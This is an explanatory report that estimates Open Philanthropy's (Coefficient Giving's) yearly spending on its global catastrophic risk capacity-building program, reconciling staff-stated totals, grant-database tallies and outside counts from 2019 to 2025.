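# Annual spending of Open Philanthropy's global catastrophic risk capacity-building program

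## What the program funds and where its boundaries lie

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has a team whose job is to get more people working on global catastrophic risks and to help them do it well. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe harm to people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. The team and its grants ("the program") have had several names, and the current one is Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

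Claire Zabel, then the team's head, wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (March 2022) that the program committed about $17 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy told job applicants in autumn 2023 that the figure for 2022 was over $100 million. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal puts the 2025 figure at over $150 million, roughly nine times the 2019 figure. All three figures come from the funder's own staff and depend on what one includes in the program and what one counts as spending in a given year.

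### Who recommends the grants and who pays

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In a conversation published by Stanford University's philanthropy centre, Stanford PACS, Tuna said the couple set up this shared research team instead of hiring staff for their own foundation.

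Open Philanthropy's staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of what they recommend. The official grant pages therefore describe grants as recommendations. In *Aaron Mayer*, for instance, Open Philanthropy writes that it "recommended a grant of $85,000" to Mayer for community-building work. When staff write that the team "gave away" or "directed" some amount, they mean the amount it recommended in grants.

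In its letter on 2025, Coefficient Giving reported directing over $1 billion across all its causes. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the amount from the year before. Bergal does not say whether the program's $150 million includes any money from these other donors.

### What capacity building means in practice

Capacity building is spending meant to increase the number and ability of people working on a problem. It includes funding a course that teaches future researchers to test AI models for dangerous behaviour, whereas funding a laboratory to run those tests is direct work.

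Zabel argued for capacity building in 2022 on the grounds that plenty of funding was available but most of the projects she cared about were short of suitable people. Bergal argues that someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field, for the rest of the friend's career, has nearly doubled their own lifetime impact. This works only if outsiders can deliberately change a person's career, which most of the program's grants are meant to do.

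Many of the attempts begin at universities. The program funds student groups, and in 2023 it cited as examples the groups at Harvard and MIT that focus on technical alignment research, or how to get AI systems to act as their developers intend. In spring 2024 it was also running a University Organizer Fellowship, one of the funding schemes listed in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*.

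The program funds fellowships and research training for people who already want to do the work. MATS, which places new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, is among its biggest grantees. Some grants of this kind are much smaller. ERA received about $2.3 million in 2025 for two research fellowships on AI risk and a conference, according to the grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *ERA*. ARENA, which trains people in machine-learning engineering for technical jobs in alignment, received about $1 million in January 2025, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. The program also pays for courses by supporting organisations such as BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online, and by giving grants to people who develop new courses.

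The program also funds individuals, through career-transition grants and scholarships that let students and professionals spend time moving into the field. These make up a large share of its grants by number, and the 2022 total covered hundreds of grants. Zabel acknowledged that they tend to achieve less per dollar than, for example, the program's funding for full-time careers advisers at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. She thought they could still be worth making because they take less time from people already in the field, and she considered that time scarcer than money.

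The program funds conferences and shared offices where people already interested in global catastrophic risks can meet. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, hosts several organisations and has run fellowships and workshops. The program also funds The Curve, a conference on AI, and events run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit.

Finally, the program gives general support to organisations in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, partly by comparing very different causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, are both large and long-standing grantees. A grant of more typical size is the $687,589 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Global Challenges Project, partly for a summer program for leaders of effective altruism groups. The program has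 always focused on the movement's longtermists, who believe that improving the very long-run future should be a priority now, above all by preventing catastrophes that would cut it short.

The team's best evidence that this funding changes careers is a pair of surveys, from 2020 and 2023, of people doing or likely to do valuable work on catastrophic risks. Bergal reports that in 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one program or organisation that the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter of the 329 respondents named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named the EA Global conferences or their regional versions. Respondents wrote these answers without a list to pick from, which makes the result more convincing. But the survey covered people who had already entered the field or looked likely to, so it provides little evidence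 of how many others took the same courses or went to the same conferences and then did something else. The team was also assessing the effects of its own grants.

### Names, leaders and place in the organisation

Nick Beckstead ran this work part-time until Zabel took it over. She dates the handover to early 2019, but her official Coefficient Giving biography, *Claire Zabel*, gives 2018 as the year she began running the team. Bastian Stern and Eli Rose joined her in 2020 and Bergal in 2021, so four people were responsible for the program when Zabel published her update.

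In that update Zabel used the name "Longtermist EA Movement-Building team", though a month earlier Open Philanthropy had already referred to its "existing program in effective altruism community growth". The longer label, "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", distinguished the program from a new sister program for global health. The sister program's matching label was in use by 21 July 2022, when *Incoming Program Officer for Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing)* (Robinson, 2022) announced its first head. By November 2023 the team was recruiting under its present name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and the division above it had likewise changed its name from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks".

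Zabel led the team until 2024 and now heads a separate Coefficient Giving team, Short Timelines Special Projects, which looks for projects that would matter most if very powerful AI arrives soon. Rose directs the capacity-building team. By March 2026 the team had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking capacity on AI, and Bergal described its focus as mostly AI "these days".

In November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed more than its name. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation also turned its programs into funds that other donors can join, each with its own page of featured grants in place of one central database. The capacity-building team's work is now split between two of these funds. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page lists Rose as director of the first, which covers work outside the dedicated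 AI and biosecurity funds, including support for the effective altruism movement and for people changing careers. The second is the AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, lists capacity building as one of four strands of the AI work. A grant to train AI safety researchers may thus appear under the AI fund and a grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism under the Opportunities fund, although the same team made both. The Opportunities page shows a little over 250 grants, whereas Open Philanthropy had credited the program with more than 1,310 in July 2025, so the page is not a complete record of the program's grants.

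### What the program's totals leave out

The sister program's spending is the easiest to count by mistake, since for a time the two programs' names differed only in the words in brackets. Open Philanthropy announced the sister program in February 2022. According to Open Philanthropy's *New grantmaking program*, the existing program judged effective altruism projects by their value for the long-term future, while the new one would judge them by their value for the health and wellbeing of people and animals today. The two could share the cost of a grant that looked good by both standards.

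The sister program, now called Effective Giving & Careers, spends its money rather differently. Basnak and Snowden (2025) report in *Updates on Open Philanthropy’s Effective Giving & Careers Program* that about 71% of its funding had gone to groups that raise donations for effective charities, and only 13% to developing talent. The program is also small. It committed $28 million through 37 grants from its launch in July 2022 to March 2025, or about $10 million a year. Including it in the capacity-building total would overstate that total by about a tenth in a year like 2022, which would not change the overall picture.

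The boundary with the AI teams is harder to draw. Coefficient Giving has separate teams for technical AI safety and AI governance, which also fund training. In 2023 the governance team wanted a grantmaker to specialise in "talent pipelines", and Coefficient Giving lists field-building as part of that team's portfolio, which totalled over $140 million in 2025. The biosecurity team has also long funded talent development in its own field.

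Two grants to FAR.AI show that the boundary between programs can be hard to draw. According to text copied in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years in September 2025 to expand FAR.AI's research, including a new technical internship and fellowship program, and booked the grant under AI risk. In the same year it recommended $6,650,000 over two years for FAR.AI's events and outreach and, according to the same page, booked that grant under the capacity-building program. The larger grant equals almost a fifth of the capacity-building program's total for 2025. Only part of it pays for training, but a few such grants would noticeably change any estimate of Open Philanthropy's total spending on capacity building.

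The program's totals also include some direct work. In its call for AI proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy said the money was "not primarily intended to fund direct work" but that it expected many grants to contain some. The program's total is best read as what one team recommended, and is a poor measure of everything Open Philanthropy spent on bringing people into the field.

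The program's figures are not comparable with some larger published figures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, but these cover technical AI safety, security and field-building together.

### Commitments, disbursements and award dates

A multi-year grant can count toward different years' spending depending on whether one uses the approval date, the payment dates, or the date in the public grants database. Suppose the team approves $2 million in December 2022 for a two-year fellowship. The grantee receives $1 million in January 2023 and $1 million in January 2024, and the database dates the grant January 2023.

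The *commitment* is the full sum promised, counted when the team approves the grant even if payment takes years. A *disbursement* is money actually paid to the grantee in a given year. The *award date* is the month that the database attaches to the grant, and anyone who adds up published grants by award date will put the whole sum in that month's year. The imaginary fellowship then looks like this:

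| Year | Commitments | Disbursements | Sum by award date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| 2023 | $0 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 2024 | $0 | $1 million | $0 |

All three columns total $2 million, but each has a different figure for 2023. Over a long period of steady spending, these differences would mostly cancel out. In a fast-growing program they do not, because new commitments exceed the payments on old ones. Large grants widen the differences. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and other training programs, announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and counting by commitments would put the full amount in a single year.

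Grant amounts can also change. Open Philanthropy changed the size of the ARENA grant in May 2025, four months after its award date, so two people who correctly added up the database in different months could get different totals.

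## Yearly totals stated by staff

Staff have published totals for five of the seven years from 2019 to 2025. The figures come from three documents by different authors, written up to four years apart.

| Year | Staff total | Exact wording | Speaker and source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $17 million | "~$17M in the area in 2019" | Claire Zabel, forum update | March 2022 |
| 2020 | about $26 million | "~$26M in 2020" | Zabel, same update | March 2022 |
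| 2021 | about $60 million | "~$60M in 2021" | Zabel, same update | March 2022 |
| 2022, first months only | over $65 million | "we've already committed >$65M" | Zabel, same update | March 2022 |
| 2022, full year | over $100 million | "we directed over $100 million across hundreds of grants" | Open Philanthropy, job description | Autumn 2023 |
| 2023 | none found | | | |
| 2024 | none found | | | |
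| 2025 | over $150 million | "gave away over $150M in 2025" | Asya Bergal, forum post | By 14 March 2026 |
| 2026 | none found | | | |

Zabel's figures are commitments. The other two documents use less precise verbs, but their figures are most likely also amounts the team recommended. If Bergal meant payments, commitments in 2025 were probably higher than $150 million.

Zabel's figure for early 2022 is the least certain in the table. Some key terms of the grants it covers were still unsettled when she wrote. A small part of the money was for regranting programs, in which another organisation chooses the final recipients, and she warned that this organisation might later report the same money as its own. A few unusually large grants also raised the total. She was unsure how much the team would give in all of 2022.

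### The years without a figure

The job description and Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023) both date from autumn 2023, too early for a full-year total. The *AMA* was a question-and-answer session in which Eli Rose of the capacity-building team took part.

In Open Philanthropy's annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, chief executive Alexander Berger (2025) describes capacity-building grantees and two new calls for proposals but does not state the program's total spending for 2024. He does report that the technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do.

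Open Philanthropy recommended just under $800 million across all its causes in 2023 and, according to a later job advertisement, $650 million in 2024. These totals give only a loose upper limit on the program's spending. The drop of almost a fifth is a good reason not to assume that the program grew smoothly through the missing years.

Coefficient Giving expects its Global Catastrophic Risks division to move around $1 billion in grants in 2026. The table excludes this figure because the division includes the teams for technical AI safety, AI governance, short-timelines projects and biosecurity as well as the capacity-building team. In its forum announcement of the same hiring round, Coefficient Giving likewise describes the money as going to "AI safety and catastrophic biorisk".

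Staff use the $1 billion figure to mean different things. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who leads the AI governance team, expects roughly $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus money from other donors. His figure excludes biosecurity. Both versions may be true after rounding, but neither shows how much the capacity-building team will grant. If the $1 billion were the program's own total, the program would have grown almost sevenfold in a year.

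### Growth up to 2022, and a mismatch

By Zabel's figures, the program's spending grew by 53% in 2020 and by about 130% in 2021. The job description's figure of "over $100 million" for 2022 is at least 67% higher than her $60 million for 2021.

However, the job description also says that the 2022 figure was "more than double the previous year's funding". If Open Philanthropy was using Zabel's figure of $60 million for 2021, the team directed more than $120 million in 2022. If the 2022 total was only just above $100 million, Open Philanthropy must have been using a 2021 figure of around $50 million or less.

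The simpler explanation is that the 2022 total was above $120 million. "Over $100 million" would still be true, and the job description uses similarly round figures elsewhere, giving the AI governance program's yearly target as over $100 million and the biosecurity team's grants to date as over $200 million. The team had committed over $65 million by March, so it needed at most another $55 million in the rest of the year to reach $120 million. This would take about $6 million a month, only a little more than the 2021 average of $5 million.

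Zabel wrote within three months of the end of 2021, and the job description came out a year and a half later, so the two totals for that year may reflect different counts. In the meantime, the team could have moved a grant into 2022, reduced one, or transferred one to another program. A single $10 million grant would be enough to explain the gap.

In both cases, growth in 2022 was above 100%, provided the job description's figures for the two years use the same counting method. The 67% comes from dividing one source's minimum by another source's estimate and is probably too low.

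### Growth after 2022

If the totals for 2022 and 2025 were exactly $100 million and $150 million, the program grew by half in three years, or roughly 14% a year. If it had kept growing at 67% a year, it would have granted about $460 million in 2025.

Both "over" figures are minimums, though, and the yearly growth rate is sensitive to the true totals. The table shows the rate from 2022 to 2025 under different assumptions about those totals.

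| | 2025: $150 million | 2025: $160 million | 2025: $175 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022: $100 million** | 14% | 17% | 21% |
| **2022: $120 million** | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| **2022: $130 million** | 5% | 7% | 10% |

Given the "more than double" claim, the middle and bottom rows deserve at least as much weight as the top one. So although the 14% rate comes from two minimums, it is not a lower limit, because a higher 2022 total would make later growth slower. But every rate in the table is far below those of 2020 to 2022, so the slowdown does not depend on the exact values of the two totals.

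Money from other donors could lower the growth rate further. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of the whole organisation's 2025 total. If the same were true of the program and Bergal included that money, Good Ventures' part would be about $120 million, up only 6% a year from $100 million in 2022. There is no particular reason to think the program's share matched the organisation's, but a change in the mix of donors could account for a good part of the increase.

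The average growth rate also doesn't show whether the program's grants rose steadily or stayed flat and then jumped, since the staff totals fit both equally well. If grants had grown by 14% every year, the program would have granted about $114 million in 2023 and $131 million in 2024. But *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation's total giving rose by over 50% in 2025. If the program's giving also rose by that much, and its 2025 total was close to $150 million, it granted about $100 million in 2024, no more than in 2022.

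In 2022 Zabel hoped that hiring more good grantmakers would let the team double its giving "several more times". By 2025 the team had grown from four people to about eleven. The stated total was two and a half times that of 2021, or between one and two doublings.

### Comparison with the technical AI safety team

The technical AI safety team's grantmaking has grown much faster recently. The team reported $40 million in grants for 2024 and expected more than $130 million for 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, a job advertisement that closed in November 2025.

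The capacity-building program still has the highest stated total of the three main AI teams, at over $150 million, compared with over $140 million for AI governance. The order is uncertain because the margins are small, all three figures are minimums, and the technical team's is a forecast. The gap between the program and the technical team was probably much wider in 2024. The program's spending would have had to fall by at least 60% from 2022 to be as low as $40 million in 2024, and nothing staff have published suggests such a large drop.

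The two teams' totals are similar, but their amounts per person differ. The technical team had three grantmakers when it advertised, so its forecast works out to more than $43 million per grantmaker. The capacity-building team's total works out to about $14 million for each of its 11 staff. The comparison is rough because Bergal counts staff, some of whom may not make grants.

Grant size explains part of the difference. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Ben Smith, 2026). FAR.AI's research grant that September was nearly $29 million. The technical team names both organisations among its grantees, and if it made both grants, they account for about half of its expected total for 2025. The capacity-building team also makes large grants, but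 in 2022 it spread its money over hundreds of grants.

Programs that spend similar amounts can differ in impact. When Bergal joined in 2021, she split her time between technical safety and capacity-building grants, and she came to think the capacity-building team was several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. She now considers the opportunities in technical safety significantly better than they were then. Her judgment may be biased, since she chose capacity building and was writing to recruit others to it, though she had done both jobs.

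### Money moved as a measure of impact

Zabel warned that her totals could be misleading as a proxy for impact. They measure "money moved", the amount a funder gives out, but grants differ greatly in how much good they do per dollar. She estimated that, even among grants good enough to fund, the best tenth achieved at least ten times as much per dollar as the worst tenth.

The program's impact may therefore have grown at a very different rate from its spending. In the extreme case, all of the $17 million in 2019 went to grants as good as the best tenth, and every dollar added by 2025 went to grants as poor as the worst tenth. The good done each year would then have risen by less than 80%, while spending rose almost ninefold. If the added money instead went to better grants than before, impact would have grown faster than spending. The yearly totals would be the same in both cases. Zabel's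 ratio was also only her impression, given without data, of the grants the team was making around 2022.

She also worried that praise for measurable, impressive results would draw the team towards projects that spend a lot of money or reach a lot of people. On reflection, the team slightly favoured more targeted work, such as helping exceptionally promising people become more involved. She was willing to spend more money to save the time of people already in the field, so some of the higher spending may have saved time rather than produced additional results.

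Zabel published the totals because they were among the easier figures to report. She also thought they mostly tracked the growth in projects and funding opportunities her team was working with, which she considered more important but harder to measure.

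## Yearly totals from the grants database

Outsiders can check the staff totals, and try to fill in the missing years, by adding up the grants that Open Philanthropy published. The central database, which the organisation kept until late 2025, lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and award date. The focus area shows which program a grant belongs to, so the program's total for a year is the sum of the grants with its focus area and an award date in that year.

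An outsider's unofficial tally of the grants database gives about $72.5 million for 2022. It adds up at least 44 entries that, as of 2023, had a 2022 award date and the program's old label, "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Open Philanthropy staff put the year's spending at over $100 million, so the tally misses more than a quarter of the money.

The staff total also covered hundreds of grants, not 44. The difference is partly because one entry can stand for many grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives the example of the University Organizer Fellowship, which appears in the 2022 list as a single entry of $3.1 million.

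Most of the missing money is in a few grants that the search does not find. The table adds them one at a time.

| Grants included | Total for 2022 |
|---|---|
| 44 entries with the program's old label | $72.5 million |
| plus general support for the Centre for Effective Altruism | $98.5 million |
| plus scholarships for people early in their careers | $103.3 million |
| plus grants for the MATS research training program | $108.3 million |

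The totals in the lower rows fit "over $100 million" well, but knowing that figure in advance makes it easy to choose grants that add up to it. For 2023 and 2024 there is no staff total to guide that choice, and an outsider would have little reason to look for grants beyond those with the label. The true 2022 figure may also be well above $100 million, since the lower rows leave out any unpublished grants.

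### Grants under other labels

Leaving out the Centre for Effective Altruism's grant would distort the yearly totals more than leaving out any other. Open Philanthropy describes it as two grants totalling $26 million and places it in the focus area of growing the community that works on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid, lists the same $26 million in its separate *Grants Database* under "Effective Giving and Careers". That is the current name of the sister program, which started four months after the grant's award date of March 2022. Filtering the Good Ventures list by topic therefore credits the money to the wrong program.

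The scholarships, worth $4,823,000 and dated February 2022, are under "Other Areas" in the same list. According to their full title, they are for people interested in improving the long-term future, so they resemble the program's other career grants. Filtering by the topic column alone would exclude them.

A total based on the database's labels would show new capacity-building money in 2025 for MATS, a program that Open Philanthropy was already funding in 2022. In November 2022, MATS, then called SERI MATS, received two grants totalling about $3.6 million. Two smaller grants earlier that year brought the sum to $5.1 million. All four were listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the AI program's label. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was listing MATS grants under capacity building, including two worth a combined $2.3 million for research during the winter 2024–2025 cohort.

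Some recipients have grants under two labels. Open Philanthropy listed $630,000 for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" and $1.5 million for the same group's teaching under "Global Catastrophic Risks", although teaching students would ordinarily count as capacity building.

When the program changed its name, Open Philanthropy also changed the labels on old grants. A $4.1 million grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2020 is listed under a name the program adopted about three years later. This isn't a problem in a single recent copy of the database, but anyone who combines an old copy with a new one has to match the names by hand, or the same program will look like two.

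An early analysis, *Linear regressions of the annual amount granted*, fitted a straight line to each focus area's yearly totals from 2015 to 2021, in August 2022 prices. The line for "Effective Altruism Community Growth" rose by only $2.2 million a year. A line fitted the same way to Claire Zabel's totals for 2019 to 2021, with zero for every earlier year, rises by about $8.9 million a year. Including actual spending before 2019 would make that line somewhat flatter, but the label still seems to have included only a fraction of the growth. Some of the rest may have been under a separate label, "Longtermism", which rose by $8.8 million a year.

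### Large grants, long grants and dates

The $26 million grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism is about a quarter of a $100 million total. Leaving it out would change the total more than leaving out all 27 grants under $1 million in the 2022 list, which add up to less than $7 million.

The same problem affects 2021. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Event Venue* lists a $23.2 million grant, awarded in December 2021, to buy, renovate and run Wytham Abbey, a conference venue in Oxford. If Zabel counted this grant in her $60 million for 2021, it made up almost two fifths of that year's spending. Without it, spending would have been about $37 million, and growth over 2020 would have been roughly 40% instead of 130%.

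The Wytham Abbey grant was large and came late in 2021, which could also explain why the staff figures for 2021 and 2022 do not quite match. If Open Philanthropy later counted the grant in 2022, the 2021 total would have dropped to around $37 million, and any 2022 total above $74 million would be "more than double" that. There is no direct evidence that Open Philanthropy did this.

The award dates are also hard to reconcile with Zabel's statement that the team had committed more than $65 million by March 2022. Entries dated January to March 2022 total $16 million under the program's label, or $47 million with the Centre for Effective Altruism's grant and the scholarships. At least $18 million of what she counted must therefore have a later award date, have another label or be missing from the database.

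A multi-year grant can add a lot to a single year's total. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,644,020 for an office in Harvard Square. The money was for a five-year lease and refurbishment, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Grant kvczgfvbaN*. Spread evenly, that is about $1.5 million a year, but a database total counts all $7.6 million in 2023. The 2022 total includes an earlier $8.9 million for the same office.

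### Revised, late and missing entries

Revisions to grant amounts have so far been a minor problem. The Wytham Abbey grant first appeared as $23,212,677, and a June 2023 update by Open Philanthropy lowered it by about $33,000, to $23,179,563. Good Ventures lists $85,000 for a science quiz with an effective altruism theme, while Open Philanthropy lists $97,500. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy also updated the largest entry in the 2022 list, $11.4 million for the Effective Ventures Foundation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support*, which does not give the earlier amount.

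Cancelled grants matter even less. Coefficient Giving says that over 99.5% of the grants it has conditionally approved ended up receiving funding.

Missing entries are a more serious problem. Open Philanthropy said that it published almost all its grants, but left some out to protect grantees' safety or privacy, or because publicity would help their political opponents. It published others late because the grantee wanted to announce the news first or because staff had a backlog. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving now promises to publish most entries "within a few months of making the grant". In October 2025, the newest grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks" on Good Ventures' site dated from June. That delay fits the promise, but it means that a total for the current year is always too low.

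An entry can also lack an amount. In November 2025, the front page of Open Philanthropy's database included an AI safety grant to the University of Texas at Austin with a blank amount. A spreadsheet would treat the blank as zero without warning.

### Running totals on the program's page

The program's own page avoids some of these problems because it gives totals that Open Philanthropy calculated itself. In a copy from about May 2024, the totals were more than 1,080 grants and more than $350 million. By July 2025, they had risen to more than 1,310 grants and more than $500 million. The difference is about $150 million in 15 months, or about $120 million a year.

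The rounding makes that figure much less precise than it looks. If Open Philanthropy rounded down to the nearest $50 million, the true total was between $350 million and $400 million at the start and between $500 million and $550 million at the end. The increase could be from $100 million to $200 million, or $80–160 million a year.

This range fits the staff totals, but it does not show how much the program granted in 2024. If the program granted $100 million in 2024 and $150 million in 2025, eight months at the 2024 rate and seven at the 2025 rate would total $154 million, very close to the increase on the page. But if the program grew steadily and granted $131 million in 2024, the same calculation would give $175 million, which is also within the range.

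The running totals limit how much the program could have spent in 2023. Staff totals for 2019 to 2022 add up to at least $203 million. Subtracting that from a running total of under $400 million leaves less than $197 million for everything before 2019, all of 2023 and the first four months of 2024. Even if the program had spent nothing before 2019, its average rate over those 16 months would have been below $148 million a year. A large jump in 2023 followed by a fall is therefore unlikely, unless the page left out a lot of unpublished grants. Spending at about the 2022 level would be consistent with these totals.

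Grants also seem to have become larger. The roughly 230 grants added between the two copies averaged about $650,000, twice the average for the first 1,080. Because of rounding, the newer average could be as low as about $420,000, but that is still above the highest possible average for the older grants.

The series ends with the move to separate funds. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving's page for Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities showed more than 250 grants totaling more than $400 million, about $100 million less than the program's page had shown nine months earlier. The new page covers only part of the team's work, so the two series cannot be joined.

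### The fund pages and the 2025 total

The split also makes it hard to calculate a 2025 total from the database. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to funders by the online grantmaking platform Manifund, added up the entries on both fund pages as of 15 October 2026. For 2025, it found 43 grants worth $85.0 million in the Opportunities fund and 189 worth $324.3 million in the AI fund.

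Neither figure is a total for the capacity-building program. The $85.0 million is little more than half of Asya Bergal's figure of $150 million, presumably because much of the team's AI work is now in the other fund. The two funds add up to $409.3 million, but that includes grants made by the separate technical safety and governance teams. Calculating the program's own total would require determining which team made each grant on the AI fund's list.

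The figures were also still changing more than nine months after the year ended. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the Opportunities fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund infers that Coefficient Giving changes the dates or categories of existing grants as well as adding new ones. Waiting for late entries therefore does not guarantee a more accurate total.

The public list is also missing large grants. Manifund points out that Coefficient Giving reported $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. That is more than the list's total for the whole AI fund, which should also include the governance grants.

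### Outside tallies

Several people outside Open Philanthropy have collected broader data, but most of their totals measure other things. The closest to a total for the program is a tally of spending on building the effective altruism movement, with data up to 17 June 2023. In that tally, the team accounts for about $159 million since 2016, or 55% of the roughly $290 million from all known funders.

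The staff totals for 2019 to 2022 are at least $44 million higher than the count, even though the count covers more years. Differences in scope explain only part of this gap. The count excludes direct work, but its compiler found no such grants from the team. It also includes only 40–60% of the money for some research institutes, on the grounds that they also did work other than field-building.

The larger differences are in 2020 and 2021. The count puts the team's spending at $26 million in 2021, 2.7 times the year before, which implies just under $10 million in 2020. Zabel's figures are $60 million for 2021 and $26 million for 2020. The gap over the two years is about $50 million, more than the overall difference.

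The $23.2 million grant for Wytham Abbey probably accounts for almost half of the gap. If the count's $26 million for 2021 had included it, the team would have spent less than $3 million on everything else that year, which is hard to believe after nearly $10 million in 2020. The count must have missed the grant or put it in another year. Unpublished grants and grants under other labels could make up the rest, but nobody has published a breakdown of how much each contributed.

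Regranting can also inflate totals that cover several funders. In 2022 the program gave $12.7 million to EA Funds, a group of funds that makes its own grants, for two regranting programs. Adding EA Funds' grants to Open Philanthropy's counts that money twice. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) removed such duplicates before combining the databases of Open Philanthropy, EA Funds, GiveWell and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on catastrophic risks.

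That tally also gives every amount in 2025 dollars, which raises the figures for earlier years and makes growth look slower than in the staff totals. It has no separate total for the capacity-building program. The only Open Philanthropy grants in its main category for long-term risks are those for AI, biosecurity, and science that supports biosecurity.

Its first version found that funding across effective altruism had fallen steadily since 2022. A commenter then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. After adding figures for unpublished grants and for other funders, the compiler withdrew the conclusion and warned that the new totals for 2024 and 2025 were no longer comparable with earlier years. A series for the capacity-building program built from the same database could likewise show a decline after 2022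 only because recent grants have not yet been published.

Manifund's *Trace* database is broader still, covering $2.8 billion in AI safety funding through more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. Manifund fills gaps in the data with rough estimates, which it labels. These estimates can make up most of a funder's total. Manifund says that only 9% of the $47 million in *Trace* for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from itemised grants. *Trace* organises grants by funder and cause, so it combines the capacity-building team's grants with those of Coefficient Giving's other AI teams.

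Copies of the official data can also go out of date unnoticed. The *EA Grants Database*, a site that lists grants from several funders, launched in February 2026. At launch, a user saw no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages had newer ones. The site's creator fixed the problem, but a 2025 total taken from the site before the fix would have left out the last months of the year.

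## What changed after 2022: the funder's explanations and the grants themselves

In 2022 Open Philanthropy lost about half of the money it had available to give, which was a reason to spend less. The other large funder of work on catastrophic risks collapsed the same year, and because this left good projects without money, it was a reason for Open Philanthropy to spend more. Together these events help explain why the program's spending stopped climbing steeply after 2022 but shows no sign of a deep cut.

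### Two shocks and a pause

The assets fell largely because the price of Meta shares dropped, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, still held those shares. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the assets had regained about half their losses by March 2024.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks through the FTX Future Fund, which supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. After the collapse, some of the fund's grantees never received the money they were expecting, and others faced demands to return what they had received.

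Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the returns to funding a field are logarithmic, which means that halving the total funding a field can expect doubles the good done by one more dollar. Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Without the Future Fund, its estimate of future funding for catastrophic-risk work fell by more than half, so its estimate of what an extra dollar could achieve more than doubled. Much of this increase only reversed the effect of an earlier mistake, since the Future Fund had never granted those billions. Berger admits that the prediction was very wrong.

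Open Philanthropy also raised its cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum expected good per dollar it requires of a grant. Berger argues that a higher bar excludes fewer grants in catastrophic risks than in global health. Most global health grants are about equally cost-effective and close to the bar, so a small increase excludes many of them. Catastrophic-risk grants vary much more in cost-effectiveness, and the best are far above the bar.

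Open Philanthropy first paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth, as the capacity-building program was then called. According to the announcement copied in Longterm Wiki, it hoped to set a new funding bar within about a month, and it kept making some urgent grants that were very likely to meet that bar, especially small ones. It lifted the pause in early 2023.

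A pause at the end of a year delays some grants until the next, so 2023 probably began with a backlog. But Berger writes that catastrophic-risk giving "hasn't increased much yet" and that the 2023 expansion was "more about staffing than funding". The running totals on the program's page also make a large increase in 2023 unlikely.

FTX's collapse added to the program's work. The program ran an open call for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse, which found good opportunities for the AI and biosecurity teams too. Some of the team's effort that year therefore went into grants counted in other teams' totals.

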